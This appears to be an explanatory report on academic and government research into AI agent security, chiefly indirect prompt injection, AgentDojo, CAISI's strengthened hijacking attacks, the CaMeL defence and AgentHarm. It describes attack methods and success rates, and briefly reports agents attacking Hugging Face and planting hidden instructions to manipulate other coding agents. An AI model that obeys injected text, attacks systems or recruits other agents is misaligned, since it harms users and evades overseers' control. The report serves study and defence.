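People only learn of incidents that someone detects and reports. After Anthropic's October disclosure, US officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). If companies comply, the number of known incidents could rise even if agents behave no worse than before.

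Observation also can't show how severe a failure could become. Nothing in these reports comes close to the deaths or the billion dollars of damage in California's statute, but that is partly because of luck. Most of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, before the company shut out the rest. METR doesn't know why, but suspects an outside process ended their runs. The records don't show what the agents would have done if they had kept running.

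METR has proposed that investigators of such incidents ask whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In the Hugging Face case, both questions were out of scope. To answer the first question, someone would have to put the same model in a closed copy of the situation and raise the stakes, but OpenAI has deactivated the model and restricted access to it, even for its own researchers.

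## Case histories: academic agent research that developers and governments took up

Universities can't rerun the Hugging Face break-in, but their research has changed how companies and governments test agents. How much this matters depends on the kind of influence. Other researchers may cite a study, a developer or government institute may use its test, a company may change a product because of it, and people may end up safer. Citations are easy to count, and company papers get more of them than academic papers do, but citations show only that other researchers noticed the work. Evidence that research made people safer is much rarer, partly because nobody can count the attacks it prevented.

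Indirect prompt injection is the clearest case of academic influence, because it went from a university paper to government testing and company safety reports within about two years.

### A stranger's text on a web page

By early 2023, researchers knew that a chatbot's user could make it ignore its instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that a stranger could do this too, by placing instructions in material the model would later read. The group, from Saarland University, the CISPA research centre and a German security company, named the attack "indirect prompt injection".

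Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt injection on Bing's chatbot, on code-completion tools and on small applications they built around GPT-4. At the time, Bing's chatbot could read whatever page was open in Microsoft's Edge browser. They found that text on the page could redirect the model even if the user couldn't see the text.

They also described attacks that nobody had yet carried out. One was a worm, an email that tells an assistant to forward the email to other people, whose assistants then do the same. They warned that an attacker might only need to state a goal and let the model work out the steps, and that more autonomous systems would make the problem worse.

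These demonstrations and arguments showed that the attack was possible, but they didn't include success rates, so a developer couldn't use them to tell whether a new model resisted it better than the last one.

### How AgentDojo builds and scores a case

AgentDojo made that comparison possible in 2024. In one of its Slack cases, a user asks the agent to invite Dora, whose email address is on her website, while the attacker wants the agent to send Alice a phishing link.

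For each of these tasks, Debenedetti and colleagues wrote an instruction, a list of the tool calls that would complete it, and a function that checks the result. The environment's data contains blanks where an outsider could plausibly write something, such as part of a web page. The software uses the list of tool calls to find the blanks the agent will see while doing the user's task, and puts the attack there. This avoids the fault in WASP, where an agent could pass a test without reading the attack.

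After the run, one function checks whether Dora has an invitation and another checks whether Alice has the link.

The standard attack is a note that claims to come from the user and asks the agent to do the attacker's task first. It worked on GPT-4o about half the time, while a plain order to ignore previous instructions worked only about 5% of the time. When the note addressed GPT-4o as Claude, the attack's success rate fell by about half. A low success rate for one fixed wording is therefore weak evidence that an agent is secure, and Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks.

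### Government testers rewrite the attacks

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, did this within months and reported the results in January 2025 in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Its staff spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and adding more serious attacker tasks, such as running a program from an untrusted website, stealing all of a user's cloud files, and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet.

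They then tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest of AgentDojo's own attacks worked on it 11% of the time. CAISI and its UK counterpart, AISI, wrote new attacks using some of the office tasks and tried them on others they had kept back. The best worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and Slack environments, so an attacker wouldn't need to know much about the target.

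Repeating the attacks also raised their average success rate across five attacker tasks, from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the average after 25 would have been close to 100%, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately for this reason, and because an agent that sends a harmless email does far less damage than one that runs a malicious program.

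The ETH Zurich version of AgentDojo has since incorporated most of the US government's bug fixes, according to the Department of Commerce's *AgentDojo-Inspect* page. AISI includes AgentDojo in its public library of tests.

Both institutes later helped to analyse the public prompt injection competition, which covered 37 harmful behaviours. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts and hijacked all 13 models at least once. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones too, but the reverse was not true. Attacks that a student finds on a cheap, poorly defended model may therefore not work on a better defended one.

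CAISI has also used hijacking tests to compare US models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions.

### What developers report in 2026

Developers publish safety results for new models in system cards or model cards. By mid-2026 the larger companies had mostly stopped using AgentDojo. VentureBeat compared the prompt injection tests of four developers and found that only Meta used AgentDojo, for its Llama models. Anthropic used a benchmark from AISI and Gray Swan, a security company that Carnegie Mellon researchers founded, along with an automated attack tool and 129 browser scenarios of its own. OpenAI used an internal test, and Google published no prompt injection results.

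The newer tests are harder in some of the ways CAISI had recommended. Anthropic now reports how attack success rates rise with repeated attempts and differ between settings. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the agent operated a graphical interface, the attack succeeded at least once within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

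Results have improved since then. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 System Card* (24 July 2026), no attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios. In Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% with Opus 4.8 to 2.0% with Opus 5. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

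Indirect prompt injection is still a problem. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time, compared with about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The two sets of attacks differ, so the ratio of 75 to 1 is only a rough guide. Meta says in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* that its model, like many others, is susceptible to injection attacks that adapt to the target.

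A lower success rate doesn't have to mean fewer successful attacks. If attackers tried three times as often, more attacks would succeed than before, despite the fall from 5.5% to 2.0%. Attackers also choose the weakest product. In August 2026, Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* described an attack that stole chats and personal data from users of Grok, xAI's assistant. The attack still worked, although the researchers had reported it to xAI in June. Earlier that week, another team had made Microsoft 365 Copilot give away a password from a user's inbox, which is very close to what Greshake and colleagues had predicted for email assistants in 2023.

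The history is stronger evidence that academic research improved how agents are tested than that it made them safer. Academics named the problem and built the first widely used measure of it, and governments and companies then built better ones. Some models have become much harder to hijack on those tests. But the published figures don't show how much of the improvement came from academic work, since companies that sell agents had their own reasons to fix the problem.

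### A defence that limits what injected text can do

AgentDojo also gave researchers a way to compare defences. In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues tried a simple one, in which the model chooses the tools it will need before it reads any outside material. An agent that only has to summarise emails then has no tool for sending them. The defence cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5%. But in 17% of cases, the tools the user's task required were also enough to carry out the attack, so the defence couldn't help.

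*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a defence developed by researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, including two of AgentDojo's creators. They assumed that some attacks would fool the model, so they designed CaMeL to limit the consequences rather than to make the model better at recognising attacks.

Suppose a user asks the email assistant to find Dana's message and confirm the time she proposes. One model receives only this request and writes a short program that fetches the message, extracts the time and sends Dana a reply. A second model reads the message and extracts the time, but it has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Before every tool call, it checks the call against a set of rules, such as one against sending a private file to anyone who isn't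 entitled to see it.

A stranger's instruction to forward the salary list may still fool the second model, but that model can't send anything. The instruction also can't add a step to the program, because the first model never receives it.

This security makes the agent less useful. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It therefore lost about one in twelve of the tasks that the agent could otherwise do. Somebody also has to write the rules, and a long list of them could mean frequent requests for the user's approval.

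Isolating the parts of an agent also can't stop an attack that only changes its answer, as the AgentDojo paper had already pointed out. If a hotel's listing contains text that makes the model recommend that hotel, the agent has called the right tools and broken no rule, but the user still gets bad advice. In Dana's case, a hostile message could produce the wrong time.

CaMeL's effect on products is harder to find. Its general approach is to label automatically which inputs to trust, and the comparison of 21 agent products earlier in 2026 found none that did this. Companies may use parts of the idea without saying so, but the public evidence of its influence is mostly in research.

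### AgentHarm and the user with bad intentions

AgentHarm tests how agents respond to a malicious user, whereas prompt injection tests assume the user is honest. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues released it in 2024, with 110 basic tasks in 11 categories of harm, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. It is only partly academic, since Gray Swan and AISI led the work and university researchers took part.

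Each task requires several tool calls, so the score reflects both whether an agent refuses and whether it carries out the harmful task. According to Li and colleagues, GPT-4o completed about half of the harmful tasks when asked directly, and 73% with a standard jailbreak, which is text that gets round a model's refusals.

By 2026 several leading models scored around 5% in Li and colleagues' own tests, but Grok 4.20 did far worse.

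xAI has itself reported AgentHarm and AgentDojo results, which makes it a useful example of what a company does with them. Its figures come from the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026):

| Model | Date | AgentDojo: successful attacks | AgentHarm: harmful requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 2% | 14% |
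| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 1% | 4% |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | 5% | 14% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 33% | 30% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | Not reported | Not reported |

xAI said that earlier models had been willing to help with serious crimes and easy to hijack. For Grok 4, it added a refusal policy and a warning about attacks to the model's standing instructions, and used the two benchmarks to check that these worked. The benchmarks were at least part of this change to the product, though this doesn't prove that they prompted it.

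xAI's 30% for Grok 4.20 on AgentHarm is also far below the 74% that Li and colleagues measured. Standing instructions could explain part of the gap, since xAI found that they made Grok 4 less willing to fulfil harmful requests, and outsiders may have tested Grok 4.20 without them. On AgentDojo, xAI's 33% compares with a published 40% from Li and colleagues, or 60% if their scores are reversed, as seems likely. Even a shared benchmark doesn't guarantee comparable results.

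### Tests that a company stopped reporting

Grok also provides a less successful case. Between November 2025 and April 2026, the reported success rate of AgentDojo attacks rose from at most 5% to 33%, and the AgentHarm rate at least doubled. xAI released the model anyway, writing that safety training had greatly improved resistance to attacks and that it would look into further measures, such as real-time monitoring.

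Four months later, xAI left both benchmarks out of the card for Grok 4.6, though it included five tests of engineering design. It gives no reason. Companies often drop a benchmark once every new model gets a near-perfect score, but that could explain the omission only if Grok had improved enormously since April.

The new card includes partial replacements for AgentHarm. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of dangerous or potentially dangerous requests in an internal hacking test, and with 1.0% of long attempts to talk it out of its refusals. But the card does not replace AgentDojo with any other test of indirect prompt injection. The data theft that Ars Technica described became public about a week later. It may have involved an older model, because xAI had not yet put Grok 4.6 into its consumer apps.

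This case shows that a voluntary test can do little by itself. xAI adopted two respected benchmarks, published bad results, and then stopped reporting results for either. Outsiders can run the tests themselves, as Li and colleagues did, but only after a model goes on sale, and they can't make the company act on what they find.

### Hijacked agents and agents with aims of their own

Supporters of this research argue that hijacking could lead to catastrophe because whoever hijacks an agent gains whatever power its owner has given it. CAISI's added tasks show how this could escalate, since an agent that downloads and runs an attacker's program gives away control of a computer. That is an ordinary crime on an office laptop, but it could endanger lives at a hospital or a power company. A worm like the one Greshake and colleagues described could reach many agents with one message. According to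 MeriTalk, CAISI asked for advice on securing agents in January 2026 and warned that hijacking and similar weaknesses might affect public safety.

No test so far has demonstrated harm on that scale. The argument depends on people giving agents that much power before anyone has solved the problem. That looks more plausible than it did in 2023, but it is still a prediction.

Sceptics reply that a hijacked agent is a different problem from an agent with aims of its own, which would be a danger even without attackers. Several classifications make the same distinction. Li and colleagues treat injection and loss of control as separate risks, and complain that benchmarks focus on threats from outside the agent. The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* also lists hijacking and misbehaviour separately. In its Grok 4.20 card, xAI put AgentDojo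 under malicious use and assessed loss of control with other tests, such as one for lying under pressure.

CaMeL protects the model that writes the program from outside text, but its design assumes that this model shares the user's aims. A model with a harmful aim could write a harmful program without any injection. AgentHarm has a similar limit, because a model might refuse all 110 criminal requests and still pursue an aim that no user had given it. Most of the crimes it tests, such as fraud and harassment, are also far from catastrophic in any single instance.

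The sceptics are right that success on these tests is almost no evidence about an agent's own aims, but they are less convincing if they mean that the defences are irrelevant. CaMeL's rules apply to a tool call whatever the reason for it, so a rule against sending private files would also stop a model from sending them in pursuit of its own aims. CaMeL wouldn't stop harmful actions that its rules allow.

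The AISI incident provides the most direct connection so far between prompt injection, a typical academic security problem, and loss of control. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that agents in the incident planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate other AI coding systems, which is a form of indirect prompt injection. An agent that had escaped its developer's control could use the same method to recruit others, and agents that resist injection would be harder to recruit. AISI's evidence shows only the attempt, so how well this would work is unknown.

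### Where an expert body places agent research

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* shows where a large group of experts places this work among research priorities. It came out of a meeting in May and was published in July. Its more than 100 contributors come from 13 countries and include people from universities, government institutes and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

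Its summary for policymakers puts prompt injection under "AI agents in the economy". The contributors want better defences against hijacking, environments that contain an agent's mistakes, and ways to monitor and interrupt a running agent. They also want tests of agents working together, ways to trace an agent's actions, and benchmarks that better predict reliability in real use. Their main reason is economic: worries about reliability and security discourage people from adopting agents.

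Loss of control has its own heading, and the priorities under it include tests that still work when a model recognises that it is being tested and may be hiding what it can do. This supports the sceptics' distinction. But the Consensus doesn't rank its headings, so it isn't evidence that its contributors consider agent security less important. Many of them also work on the topics they recommend, or for companies that sell agents.

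A companion report on managing agents sets out ten principles. Several apply to both problems, including giving an agent no more access than it needs, keeping records that others can check, and being able to stop the agent. The contributors consider practices for groups of agents among the least developed, which fits Hammond and colleagues' view that academics have neglected them.

The contributors also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives for developers to use them. If so, persuading companies to adopt the defences they already have against prompt injection may do more good than developing another one.
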